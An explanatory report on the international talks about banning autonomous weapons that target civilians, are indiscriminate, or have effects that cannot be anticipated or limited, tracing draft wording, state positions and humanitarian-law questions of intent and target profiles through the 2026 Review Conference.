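# Three categories of autonomous weapons proposed for prohibition: systems that target civilians, indiscriminate systems, and systems whose effects cannot be predicted or controlled

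## The law and the talks behind the proposals

An autonomous weapon is one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Official documents call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, and campaigners call them killer robots. Governments have discussed them since 2017 in an expert group that meets in Geneva under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. States in those talks, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and campaign groups have proposed outright bans on three categories of autonomous weapons: those that target civilians, those that are indiscriminate by nature, and those whose effects people cannot reasonably predict or control.

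The proposals take most of their vocabulary from international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which limits the weapons and methods that parties to a conflict may use. The fullest statement of its rules on attacks is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Some military powers, including the United States and Türkiye, have not joined the treaty, but its core rules on attacks are widely accepted as customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined.

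### Three rules for attacks

Distinction is the rule that attackers may target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. A military objective is an object that an attacker may lawfully strike because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is a military objective by its nature, while a school can become one through its use if soldiers fire from it, and stops being one when they leave. A pilot who bombs the school on a normal teaching day breaks the rule, but may not break it if a mortar crew is firing from the yard.

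The rule of proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Suppose a lone sniper fires from the roof of a block of flats where sixty people live. The sniper is a lawful target, but destroying the building to kill one rifleman would almost certainly be excessive. The judgment depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, and it requires comparing civilian harm with military advantage, which have no common unit.

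People who plan and carry out an attack must take steps to spare civilians, known as precautions in attack. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful. An artillery officer who believes that trucks at a farm carry shells should check the drone footage for signs that they carry grain, wait if the farm workers are about to go home, and hold fire if a school bus pulls up. Of these duties, verification is the hardest to apply to autonomous weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) treats the ability to select a target without human intervention as the core of a weapon's autonomy, and examines what the duty to verify then requires. Someone firing an ordinary gun can look at the target first, but an autonomous weapon's final check may depend on a sensor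 and a target profile, the pattern of sensor data that the weapon treats as a target.

### Banning a weapon and banning a use

Humanitarian law restricts weapons in two ways. It can ban a type of weapon outright, so that using it is unlawful even against soldiers in an empty desert. It can also ban certain uses of an otherwise lawful weapon, such as shooting a civilian with a rifle.

The treaty behind the Geneva talks contains both kinds of rule. Its protocol on blinding lasers bans the use of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Its protocol on incendiary weapons does not ban the weapons themselves, but forbids dropping them from aircraft on a military objective that lies within a concentration of civilians. A lawyer can apply the laser rule by looking at the laser, but applying the incendiary rule requires knowing where the target was and who lived around it,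 which nobody knows when the weapon is made.

Autonomous weapons are hard to place on either side of this line, because a change of settings or orders can alter what the same hardware does. The United States' statement to the talks, *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), gives the example of a missile that can recognise enemy tanks. The US military classes the missile as semi-autonomous if an operator picks out one tank and fires the missile at it, but as autonomous if the operator sends it to loiter over an area and find tanks itself. The American delegation used the example to ask whether the worry about autonomous weapons is about a type of weapon or about how people use weapons.

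### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) spent years on a characterisation, a working definition that doesn't commit anyone to a final one. In September 2025, the draft covered weapons able to "select and engage" a target, and a few delegations insisted on adding "identify" (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). The chair's draft of 18 December 2025 lists all three functions (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025). By June 2026, the wording described one or more weapons combined with "functionally integrated technological components" that "can identify, select, and engage a target", with no intervention by a human operating the system (Sari, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2026).

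That is also the substance of paragraph 25 of the 2026 elements for a possible instrument, which the group adopted in September 2026. Shortly before the adoption, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record how the group understood the paragraph, according to an automatic and unofficial United Nations transcript. On this understanding, the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them. The system's intended purpose and primary function do not matter, and the group had considered and declined proposals framed in those terms. A manufacturer therefore could not escape paragraph 25 by describing a self-targeting drone as a reconnaissance aircraft. The blinding-laser protocol takes the opposite approach by using the words "specifically designed".

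The chair's second point concerned how narrowly people must choose the target before the weapon stops counting as autonomous. Under the first of two sentences on this in subparagraph (a), a weapon still counts as autonomous even if people have settled in advance a set of potential targets or the characteristics those targets share. Under the second, it does not count if people have chosen the specific target or "specific group of targets" that it engages. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that delegations spent much of the last week debating that phrase. Bangladesh argued that a "specific group" might mean a category within which the weapon picks individual targets, and preferred "group of specific targets". Ireland, supporting a proposal from Brazil, worried that the operator's original assessment of the target becomes less reliable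 the longer and farther a weapon travels.

In den Bosch answered Bangladesh's question in his statement and left the order of the words unchanged. A "specific group" is one that the personnel behind the attack have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they choose only a category or class of targets, and the system works out what to strike within it, the weapon still fits the characterisation. For example, a gunner who marks four tanks in a column and sends four missiles at them has chosen a specific group. A commander who sends a drone to destroy any air-defence radar it finds in a valley has chosen a class, so the drone is an autonomous weapon. When the chair invited comments, only Türkiye spoke. It did not contest this reading, but noted that the paragraph is descriptive and leaves future understandings open.

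The American missile is harder to classify. It can search for tanks on its own, so a test of capability seems to cover it even when an operator aims it at one chosen tank. The second sentence of subparagraph (a), read by itself, would exclude it in that case. The chair said that "is capable of" also governs the manner of engagement, which favours the stricter reading, and that the two sentences "are to be read together". A state that preferred the looser reading could still cite wording in the text to support it.

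Delegations also disagreed over the word "lethal". South Korea wanted the opening sentence to mention lethal force. Panama objected that a definition confined to killing would be too narrow, because humanitarian law also protects civilians from injury and protects civilian objects. Subparagraph (b) was the compromise. New Zealand's delegate said the point to preserve was that a particular use may injure people or damage things without killing anyone. Attacking only radars therefore does not put a drone outside the scope of the talks.

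### Two tiers, and human judgement and control

Most proposals follow a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript for 3 September, Switzerland's delegate described the approach as "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others", and said Switzerland would judge the final text by whether it kept this approach. The three categories belong to the first tier. A weapon that falls just outside all of them would still have to meet the conditions of the second, so the decision in a borderline case matters somewhat less.

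Those conditions are clearest in an earlier version of the draft, which the chair, in den Bosch, described in a 2025 briefing to UN member states, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. That version included limits on the types of target and on the duration, geographical scope and scale of an operation, such as a cap on the number of engagements and a mechanism for self-destruction or self-deactivation. Such limits, when people set them before use, are the weapon's mission parameters. Under that version, the system should not modify these parameters without "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

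The second tier depends mostly on the phrase "human judgement and control", and states have never agreed on exactly how much it requires. Judgement is roughly what the rules on attacks already expect of a person, which is to decide that the target is a military objective and that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. Control is whatever keeps the weapon within that decision afterwards. In den Bosch asked in the briefing whether an operator who only takes the device out of its box has intervened, answered "Probably not", and left open what would count as intervention. The phrase does not have to mean that a person operates the weapon throughout. A sentry gun that fires only inside a fenced strip, for one night, at vehicles above a certain size, may be under a fair degree of control with nobody steering it.

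The 2026 elements still require control and human judgement, but they don't give these terms the settled meaning that some governments wanted. In a statement read out before the adoption, Türkiye said that these references set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of use. A week later, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Russia told a preparatory meeting that states should decide for themselves on the forms and methods of control. The ICRC and many campaigners use a more demanding term, "meaningful human control".

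### How the talks work

The treaty is the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework convention whose main text holds general provisions. Its five protocols each set out rules for a specific category of weapons, as Løvold (2026) explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. A binding agreement on autonomous weapons would most naturally become a sixth protocol. The convention has 128 parties, including all the major military powers, and in den Bosch considers this membership its advantage over other weapons treaties. But the parties decide by consensus, so any single state can block a decision.

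In 2023 the parties gave the expert group three years to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument", and left open what kind of instrument it would be (quoted in United Nations, 2025). The result might therefore become a treaty, a political declaration or something else. In the final week, France reminded the group that it had no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

The group met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026. From the second session of 2024 it worked on a "rolling text" that the chair revised between meetings. The 2026 document list from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) includes rolling texts dated 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026, a draft final report of 7 July, a revision of 3 September, and the final report. Paragraph numbers changed between versions, so a paragraph number is clear only with the name and date of its draft. On 3 September the chair deleted paragraph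 34, because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language while "should" risked weakening existing obligations, and the old paragraph 36 became 35.

The group officially adopted its report by consensus on Friday 4 September 2026, though the session ended in the early hours of the 5th, after the chair had proposed that the meeting "stop the clock". The elements cover the characterisation, the application of humanitarian law and related prohibitions, control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility and accountability.

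Delegations cut a good deal of the text in the last days of the talks. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes the weakening to certain states, including Russia and the United States. The cuts it lists include references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The scope also narrowed from international law as a whole to humanitarian law alone. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty and has reason to emphasize the cuts, but Austria, which had joined the consensus, also complained that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes. Both still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

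### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report recommended that the convention's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide, by consensus, on the group's future work. By the September session, 76 states supported going further and negotiating a binding instrument. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, a majority of its members. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed a mandate to negotiate a new protocol over twenty-five days of meetings in 2027.

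The conference opened on 16 November and was due to close on the 20th, but it ran into the morning of Saturday the 21st. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter account from the advocacy group Lex International, describes how the wording changed through the last night. Proposals for a protocol gave way to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the screen showed a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone.

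The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The legal news service Jurist reports that the expert group has a two-year mandate to do this, covering 2027 and 2028. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, also gives 2028 as the target date and stresses that the parties did not commit to binding rules. The parties put off choosing between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is done, and the group is to recommend one or the other. The group may still write the three prohibitions into its text, but the agreed phrase does not require it to, and the consensus rule lets any one party keep them out.

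## How the proposed texts define the three categories

In 2027, the expert group will have existing versions of the three prohibitions to work from. States, the ICRC and the group itself have written them since at least 2019, and they differ in which weapons they would ban. The chair's draft of 18 December 2025 sets out all three prohibitions in consecutive paragraphs of section III.

Paragraph 1 of the GGE on LAWS draft prohibits "in all circumstances" the use of autonomous weapons that are "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", "inherently indiscriminate", or "otherwise incapable of being used in compliance with IHL" (international humanitarian law). Paragraph 2 prohibits their use where the effects of an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" to the degree that humanitarian law requires in the situation. Paragraph 3 prohibits directing attacks with them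 at civilians or civilian objects. The group had accepted this wording only provisionally, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

Paragraph 1 protects civilians by banning indiscriminate weapons, and soldiers by banning weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, meaning wounds worse than is needed to put an enemy out of action. The convention's first protocol, for example, prohibits weapons whose primary effect is to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect. An autonomous gun firing such fragments could breach paragraph 1 even if it identified enemy soldiers without error, so a breach does not show that a weapon is indiscriminate. The closing words, about weapons "otherwise incapable" of lawful use, make the exact meaning of "inherently indiscriminate" somewhat less important, because paragraph 1 covers any weapon with no lawful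 use, whatever the reason.

None of the three paragraphs specifies whom it binds. Section II of the draft notes that humanitarian law imposes obligations on "States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines", so the prohibitions would presumably cover a rebel group or a single officer as well as a government. They forbid only use or, in paragraph 3, an attack. A government could therefore build, store and export a weapon without breaking any of them, even if nobody could lawfully fire it. Paragraph 4 addressed that gap by telling states to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring such weapons, but Robert in den Bosch deleted the later version of that paragraph on 3 September 2026.

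### Where the wording came from

Much of the December draft's wording predates the rolling text. Paragraph 1 mostly repeats a formula from the expert group's 2019 report, under which an autonomous weapon "must not be used" if it was of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering, was inherently indiscriminate, or was otherwise incapable of lawful use. The December version opens instead with "It is prohibited in all circumstances to use", a phrase also used in the convention's amended protocol on mines.

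Paragraph 3 follows the convention's protocol on incendiary weapons almost word for word. That protocol prohibits making "the civilian population as such, individual civilians or civilian objects" the object of attack by incendiary weapons. The borrowing is unsurprising, because the group had a mandate to take account of the convention's existing protocols. However, paragraph 3 of the December draft omits the words "in all circumstances", which appear in the incendiary rule.

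The second half of paragraph 2 comes from Additional Protocol I. Under Article 51, an attack is indiscriminate if it uses a method or means of combat whose effects "cannot be limited as required by this Protocol". According to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*, an earlier chair's summary of the talks listed a similar rule as a possible basis for consensus, namely that it is unlawful to use weapons "with effects that cannot be limited in accordance with IHL".

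The proposals that states and the ICRC made between 2021 and 2023 define the prohibited systems quite differently. In May 2021, the ICRC recommended two bans. One covered systems designed or used in such a way that people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain their effects. The other covered systems designed or used to apply force against persons. This second ban protected soldiers as well as civilians, so the ICRC had no separate category for systems that target civilians. It had no separate category for indiscriminate weapons either, but it gave indiscriminate effects as the main reason for ruling out unpredictable ones.

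Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden submitted the European two-tier paper in July 2022. Its first tier would outlaw systems that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and its second tier would regulate the rest. Because the first tier depends on human control, it would not outlaw a well-controlled drone that a commander deliberately sends to kill civilians, though the commander would be committing a war crime.

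The 2023 draft articles of the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom are closer to the present three categories. The seven governments based the articles on existing humanitarian law, including the rule against weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. The articles would rule out weapons designed to attack civilians. They also ask that people be able to anticipate and control a weapon's effects as distinction and proportionality require in the circumstances of use. The December 2025 paragraph on effects closely resembles this requirement but uses "limited" instead of "controlled".

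The expert group's 2023 report was much less detailed because all parties had to agree to it. It stated that autonomous weapons must not be used if they cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law. It also called for states to limit, where necessary, the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. The first provision arguably covers all three categories, but the report did not list them as separate prohibitions.

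| Text | Systems that target civilians | Indiscriminate systems | Effects that people cannot predict or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC position, May 2021 | No separate ban. Rules out systems "designed or used" to apply force against any person | No separate ban. Indiscriminate effects are a reason for ruling out unpredictable systems | Rules out systems "designed or used" so that people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain their effects |
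| European paper, July 2022 | No separate ban | No separate ban | Outlaws systems completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command |
| Seven-state draft articles, 2023 | Rule out systems designed for attacks on civilians | Rule out systems that are indiscriminate by nature | Require effects that people can anticipate and control, as distinction and proportionality demand |
| Expert group report, 2023 | Only the general rule against using systems incapable of compliance | Same general rule | Same general rule |
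| GGE on LAWS, December 2025 draft | Prohibits making civilians or civilian objects the object of an attack | Prohibits use "in all circumstances" if "inherently indiscriminate" | Prohibits use if effects "cannot be anticipated and limited", as the law requires in the circumstances |

### "Designed to" and "used to"

A ban on weapons designed to attack civilians and a ban on using weapons to attack civilians cover some different cases. If engineers train a drone to recognise ambulances and dive on them, a ban based on design prohibits the drone before it is ever used, while paragraph 3 of the December draft does not apply until somebody launches an attack. If a commander sends a drone built to hunt military lorries against a food convoy, only the ban on use applies.

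Tests based on a weapon's design can also lead to disputes about its purpose. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines covers mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". Governments and campaigners have argued ever since about anti-vehicle mines with fuses so sensitive that a person can set them off. These mines endanger people on foot even though they were designed for vehicles.

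The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), published in August, used the mine treaty's language to close this gap. Its proposed paragraph 35 bis would prohibit developing and using autonomous weapons that are "designed or used" to be triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of people, or that have a target profile that otherwise represents people. The ICRC argued that without such a ban, and without a rule limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, the text does much less about the specific risks of these weapons. The December draft had a weaker rule, which restricted use to "military objects". Paragraph 35 bis is far broader than a ban on targeting civilians, and the expert group did not adopt it. At the September session, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots also called for a ban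 on anti-personnel systems.

The 2026 elements use a weapon's capabilities only to decide whether it counts as autonomous. The prohibitions, as they stood on 3 September, depended on the weapon's nature or on how people use it. A drone that can select its own targets is therefore within the scope of the text, but that ability alone does not make it prohibited. Capability would be a poor test for a ban of this sort, because almost any weapon can hit a civilian.

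### "Predicted" and "anticipated"

"Predict" and "anticipate" mean nearly the same thing in everyday English, but discussions in Geneva have tended to apply them to different things. Delegations mostly used "predictable" to describe the machine. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September 2026, a University of Nottingham representative proposed defining predictability as "reliably anticipating outputs, behavior, and performance" under foreseeable conditions of use. The prohibition in the December draft instead concerns "effects in attack". A weapon's effects can be predictable even when its behaviour is partly unpredictable. For example, an operator may know that a drone will destroy one of four tanks in a remote, fenced depot and damage nothing outside the fence, without knowing which tank it will strike.

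The word "anticipate" also has a precedent in the proportionality rule, which refers to the military advantage "anticipated", so a commander who applies the rule already has to make a forecast. Singapore's delegate relied on this to defend the word at the September session. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate said that under humanitarian law "the legal standard is prospective and not of perfect prediction", and that lawyers assess a weapon's effects from its normal, intended or expected use. The delegate was discussing the paragraphs on human judgement and control, but it would be odd for "anticipated" to require near-certainty in one paragraph and a sensible forecast in another.

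The ICRC has largely accepted the change of verb. In August 2026 it called the prohibition on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit essential, and asked states to keep it. But it argued that this prohibition, then in paragraph 32, worked together with paragraph 39(c), which required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, to put into practice the existing bans on both indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks. Human Rights Watch lists those four terms among the cuts made in the final week, so more now depends on the word "anticipated".

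### "Limited" and "controlled"

The December draft uses both "limit" and "control". Its prohibition concerns effects that people cannot anticipate and limit. Under paragraph 7B, which lists measures for human judgement and control, states should ensure that effects "can be adequately anticipated and controlled by those responsible for their use". The same subparagraph names limits on mission parameters, such as duration and area, as the means. In practice, much of the control described in the draft therefore consists of setting limits beforehand.

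"Controlled" can still suggest ongoing human control over the system. Israel objected to "human judgment and control" as a single concept because it can be read as requiring such control. Singapore made a related point about air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person probably cannot intervene usefully. "Limited" raises less of this difficulty, because a commander can limit a weapon's effects by confining it to an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes, even if nobody can intervene during that time.

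At the same session, the ICRC's representative offered a way to reconcile the two words. The representative said humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, which means being able to "anticipate, direct and limit" them, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. On this view, limiting is one part of control. Directing is another part, which the prohibition in the December draft omits, although the principle of distinction requires it anyway.

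The choice between "and" and "or" also affects which weapons are banned. If people must be able to anticipate *and* limit a weapon's effects, a weapon that fails either condition breaks the rule. A drone swarm whose spread nobody can forecast would break it even if the operator could switch the swarm off. A ban on effects that people "cannot predict *or* control" is looser, because in ordinary English the phrase usually means that they can do neither. A government could then defend the swarm by pointing to the off switch. The December wording is also ambiguous, since a lawyer could argue that "cannot be anticipated and limited" covers only effects that can be neither anticipated nor limited. The ICRC's list of things that users must be able to do makes that argument hard to sustain.

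### How much foresight is enough

Each text needs some measure of how much uncertainty is too much, because banning every weapon whose effects are slightly uncertain would rule out ordinary artillery, and no drafter has proposed that. In 2021 the ICRC used the word "sufficiently", which allows for degrees but leaves open what the understanding has to be sufficient for. Paragraph 7B of the December draft uses "adequately", which has the same problem. Australia gave an answer in September 2026, when discussing the separate requirement of predictability. It said the system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to ensure that its functioning and effects comply with humanitarian law.

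The word "reasonably" makes the test depend on what a person could foresee rather than on the machine itself. Canada's delegate suggested adding it to the paragraphs on human control, so that they would refer to effects that "can be reasonably anticipated". The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) has used the word in a similar way, arguing that users can adjust or nullify a weapon's effects only if they can "reasonably foresee" how it will react. A reasonableness standard naturally raises the question of what a competent commander could have known with the information available at the time. It allows for honest surprise, but it may be too lenient if competent commanders in general know little about how a new system behaves.

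The December prohibition uses none of these adverbs. It measures foresight by what is "required by IHL in the circumstances of their use", so it sets no threshold of its own. A weapon that is acceptable over open water may fail the same test in a town, because the law requires more of the attacker there. This is the safest formula available for governments that oppose new rules, since it can hardly require more than the law already does. Its weakness is that any disagreement about what the law requires becomes a disagreement about whether the prohibition applies.

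### What changed in September 2026

The prohibitions had changed little before the last session. They were in paragraphs 31 to 33 of the draft report, in the same order as in December. According to the ICRC, the July draft used the same test for effects, that people must be able to anticipate and limit them as the law requires. When in den Bosch introduced his revised draft on the morning of 3 September, he listed no changes to these three paragraphs among the main ones, according to the United Nations transcript.

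The United States had already proposed two edits to the civilians ban in paragraph 33, and the United Kingdom supported both, according to the United Nations transcript. One moved the phrase "as such", which the British delegate said would better reflect how the law treats civilians as opposed to civilian objects. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in fighting, whereas an object loses it by becoming a military objective. The other edit replaced "attack by" autonomous weapons with attack "by means of" them, because "by" can make the weapon sound like the attacker rather than something a person uses to attack. Both edits departed from the language of the incendiary-weapons protocol.

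On the afternoon of 3 September, Russia objected to the wording "It is prohibited in all circumstances to use" and proposed ending paragraph 31 with "must not be used", calling the change a matter of style. India sympathised and also wanted "in all circumstances" removed, though it said it would be flexible. Norway conceded that the two versions are more or less the same command, but argued that "prohibited" better reflects the two-tier approach. Switzerland pointed out that the convention's preamble refers to a principle that "prohibits" certain weapons. Cuba, Austria, Panama and Peru also defended the existing wording, and Cuba said it could not accept any dilution of the prohibition.

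Norway was right that replacing "prohibited" with "must not be used", the group's wording in 2019, barely changes the legal obligation. But "prohibited" makes it easier to argue later that states have agreed on a class of banned weapons, so supporters of a treaty had good reason to keep it. Removing "in all circumstances" might matter more, because in the laws of war that phrase normally rules out special exceptions, such as a claim that the enemy broke the rules first.

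The United States did not object to the substance of paragraph 31. It asked only to replace "which" with "that", citing American usage. The change would also make it slightly clearer that the ban covers only some autonomous weapons. The United States still had concerns about paragraphs 32 and 33. Its delegate called the concerns technical, said both paragraphs overlapped with 31 and 34, and asked why the language the group had agreed earlier was insufficient.

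Russia wanted to add to paragraph 32 a passage from the 2019 report about weighing risks during design, development, testing and deployment. The risks included civilian casualties, unintended engagements, loss of control, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists. Paragraph 32 forbids a use outright, and the passage would have added a general duty to consider risks. The chair set both paragraphs aside for further work.

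By the evening of 4 September the wording had changed again. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's statement before the adoption listed paragraphs 31 and 32 among those with formulations "expressed as must". This strongly suggests that Russia's "must not be used", or something close to it, replaced "prohibited" in at least those two paragraphs, although Türkiye did not quote them. Türkiye also cited the rule on legal reviews as paragraph 37. It had been paragraph 38 the day before, so the drafters had merged or removed a paragraph earlier in the text. That paragraph may have been one of the three prohibitions, given the overlap the Americans complained of, but the change in numbering is not enough to identify it.

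Türkiye also said it would read "must" as applying to a state only to the extent of that state's existing obligations, and would not treat any use of the word as proof of settled customary law.

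## Systems that target civilians

No government in Geneva defends attacks on civilians, so the arguments about this category concern borderline cases. The rule comes from three articles of Additional Protocol I. Article 48, cited in the ICRC's *Practice Relating to Rule 1*, contains the duty of distinction, which applies "at all times". Article 51, reproduced in Crimes of War's *Art. 51*, prohibits making the civilian population as such or individual civilians "the object of attack". Article 52 extends the same protection to civilian objects, meaning every object that is not a military objective.

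An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A bridge may meet both conditions when an armoured column is about to cross it, and neither three days later, when the front has moved thirty miles away. Before launching a weapon that might not strike for several days, someone has to consider whether the target will still be a military objective by then.

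An attack can kill civilians without being directed at them. If a shell aimed at a tank also kills a passing cyclist, the tank was the object of the attack, and the rules on proportionality and precautions cover the cyclist's death. Applying the ban therefore requires knowing what the attack was aimed at, which the damage alone cannot show.

Autonomous weapons complicate this, because engineers use the word "target" for whatever the software selects. If a drone built to find troop carriers selects a farmer's lorry, engineers would call the lorry its target, even though the commander was aiming at troop carriers. Since humanitarian law binds people, not machines, the object of the attack should be whatever the people behind it were aiming at.

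### Where intent enters

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper completed in December 2025, describes how autonomous weapons identify and strike targets. People first write a target profile, such as the shape, radar signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. A commander then activates the weapon in a particular place, for a particular time. Its sensors measure heat, movement, shape, sound or radio signals, and a match with the profile triggers a strike. The commander knows what kind of thing will trigger the strike, but not which one it will be, or exactly where or when the strike will happen.

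People can intentionally direct a system at civilians when they write its target profile or when they activate it. If engineers deliberately give a drone the outline of a water tanker that supplies a town, they have chosen civilian objects as its targets, and a commander who knows this and launches the drone is attacking those objects. A commander can also use a drone with an unobjectionable profile to attack civilians. Suppose a drone recognises armoured cars, and a commander releases it over a district knowing that the only armoured cars there belong to an aid agency. The agency is then the object of the attack, although nothing in the software refers to it.

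The weapon forms no intent of its own when it matches a target and strikes. If its sensor mistakes a combine harvester for a rocket launcher, whether anyone broke the law depends on what people knew or should have known when they switched the weapon on. However, according to the ICRC, almost all of today's autonomous weapons have a human operator who supervises them in real time and can step in. The law already requires attackers to do everything feasible to cancel an attack once they see that the target is civilian. If an operator watches a drone turn towards a school bus, has time to abort and chooses not to, a prosecutor could reasonably argue that the operator formed the intent to attack the bus at that point.

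The timing matters because lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. In the ICRC's view, each time the weapon selects and engages a target is a separate attack, and each attack begins when the weapon is activated. A drone that strikes twelve vehicles overnight would therefore carry out twelve attacks, all starting when the commander released it. The commander would have to be satisfied before then that every possible strike was lawful. The ICRC points to the convention's amended protocol on mines, under which several rules that normally apply to attacks take effect when soldiers lay a mine rather than when somebody steps on it.

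It is better to treat the attack as beginning before the sensor finds a match. If it began only at the match, attackers' legal duties would apply when nobody was making a decision. This use of the word is slightly odd, because the commander is then "attacking" a lorry that may not yet have left its garage.

Intent is harder to attribute when the people involved know different things. Suppose a contractor secretly adds ambulances to a target profile that a commander believes contains only tanks. The contractor has used the commander to target civilians. The commander may have failed to test the weapon properly but did not choose ambulances as targets. The December 2025 GGE on LAWS draft includes a paragraph that forbids making civilians the object of an attack, but the paragraph does not specify whether it binds the contractor or the commander. It seems to fit the contractor better, even though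 the contractor did not launch the weapon.

### Profiles that match civilians by proxy

A target profile is more likely to match civilians through a property such as age, sex or location than to specify them explicitly. No sensor can measure legal status, so every profile relies on a proxy for it. A profile for a warship's radar, for example, lists frequencies and pulse patterns. These signals are closely linked to a military objective because civilian vessels seldom carry naval radars.

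Being a man of fighting age is a much weaker sign of being a fighter. In a hypothetical besieged town with 4,000 men between sixteen and sixty, of whom 300 belong to an armed group, a drone that fires at any man it finds outdoors would strike about twelve civilians for each fighter if both groups went outside equally often. The presence of fighters would not excuse this, because under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I it does not deprive a population of its civilian character. A commander who knows the town's composition and still uses that target profile has made its men the target, so the ban applies even though the word "civilian" appears nowhere in the system's settings.

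An object can become a military objective because of its location (the ICRC gives the example of a hill), but a person cannot become a combatant that way. If an army orders everyone out of a district and then sends in drones to strike anything warm and upright, people who stayed because they were old, ill or unwilling to leave are still civilians. The order may have reduced the number of civilians in the district, which affects the risk of the attack, but it did not change the status of those who remained.

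Carrying a rifle is better evidence that someone is a fighter than having a beard, but in some countries police officers, hunters and shopkeepers carry rifles too. A commander who means to hit fighters but carelessly chooses a profile that also fits shepherds is not necessarily targeting shepherds. The more natural charge is an indiscriminate attack, because the commander has used the weapon in a way that strikes both groups without distinction. This commander differs from the one in the besieged town in what each knew about who would match the profile, so a court would want the test results and intelligence reports as much as the code.

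Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Software may express that doubt as a score for how likely the person is to be a lawful target, and somebody has to choose the score at which the weapon fires. They choose it in advance, without assessing any particular person. A low threshold is therefore evidence of how much the designers cared about avoiding harm to civilians, but it does not prove that they intended such harm.

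### Civilians who take part in the fighting

Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A farmer who plants a roadside bomb at dawn is a lawful target while doing it. If the farmer is back home doing farm work at noon, the protection has normally returned. A drone launched at dawn with a profile of the farmer's coat and shovel would match the farmer equally well at either time, so a match would not show whether the farmer was still a lawful target.

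Sensors also cannot detect the reason for an action, on which the law often depends. In an ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them is still protected, but one who steals them to help the other side is taking a direct part in hostilities and is a lawful target while doing so. The two thefts might look identical on camera. The ICRC concludes that nobody can reduce such judgments to numerical values for a target profile. That may be too strong for simple cases, such as a man firing a machine gun at a checkpoint, but even there the weapon would need to detect when he stopped.

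The December 2025 draft's paragraph on civilians contains no exception for those taking part in the fighting. Read literally, it would prohibit using an autonomous weapon against a civilian sniper, although a soldier with a rifle could lawfully shoot the same person. Few governments are likely to accept that reading, since most present the paragraph as a restatement of existing law, which includes the exception. Adding the exception would still be sensible, because people may read such a short rule literally.

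### Objects with both civilian and military uses

Humanitarian law has no separate category for objects with two uses. At any given time, a power station that supplies both a hospital and a tank factory is either a military objective or a civilian object. If it is a military objective, the harm to the hospital's patients counts in the proportionality assessment. If it is not, anyone who deliberately attacks it is attacking a civilian object.

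Vehicles are difficult for a machine to classify as military or civilian. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. It is a military objective only while the army uses it that way. A drone searching for that model would also find others like it, including ones carrying families away from the front. An army can also plan to use an object that it has not used yet. Attackers then have to infer the enemy's intentions, which sensors cannot reliably detect.

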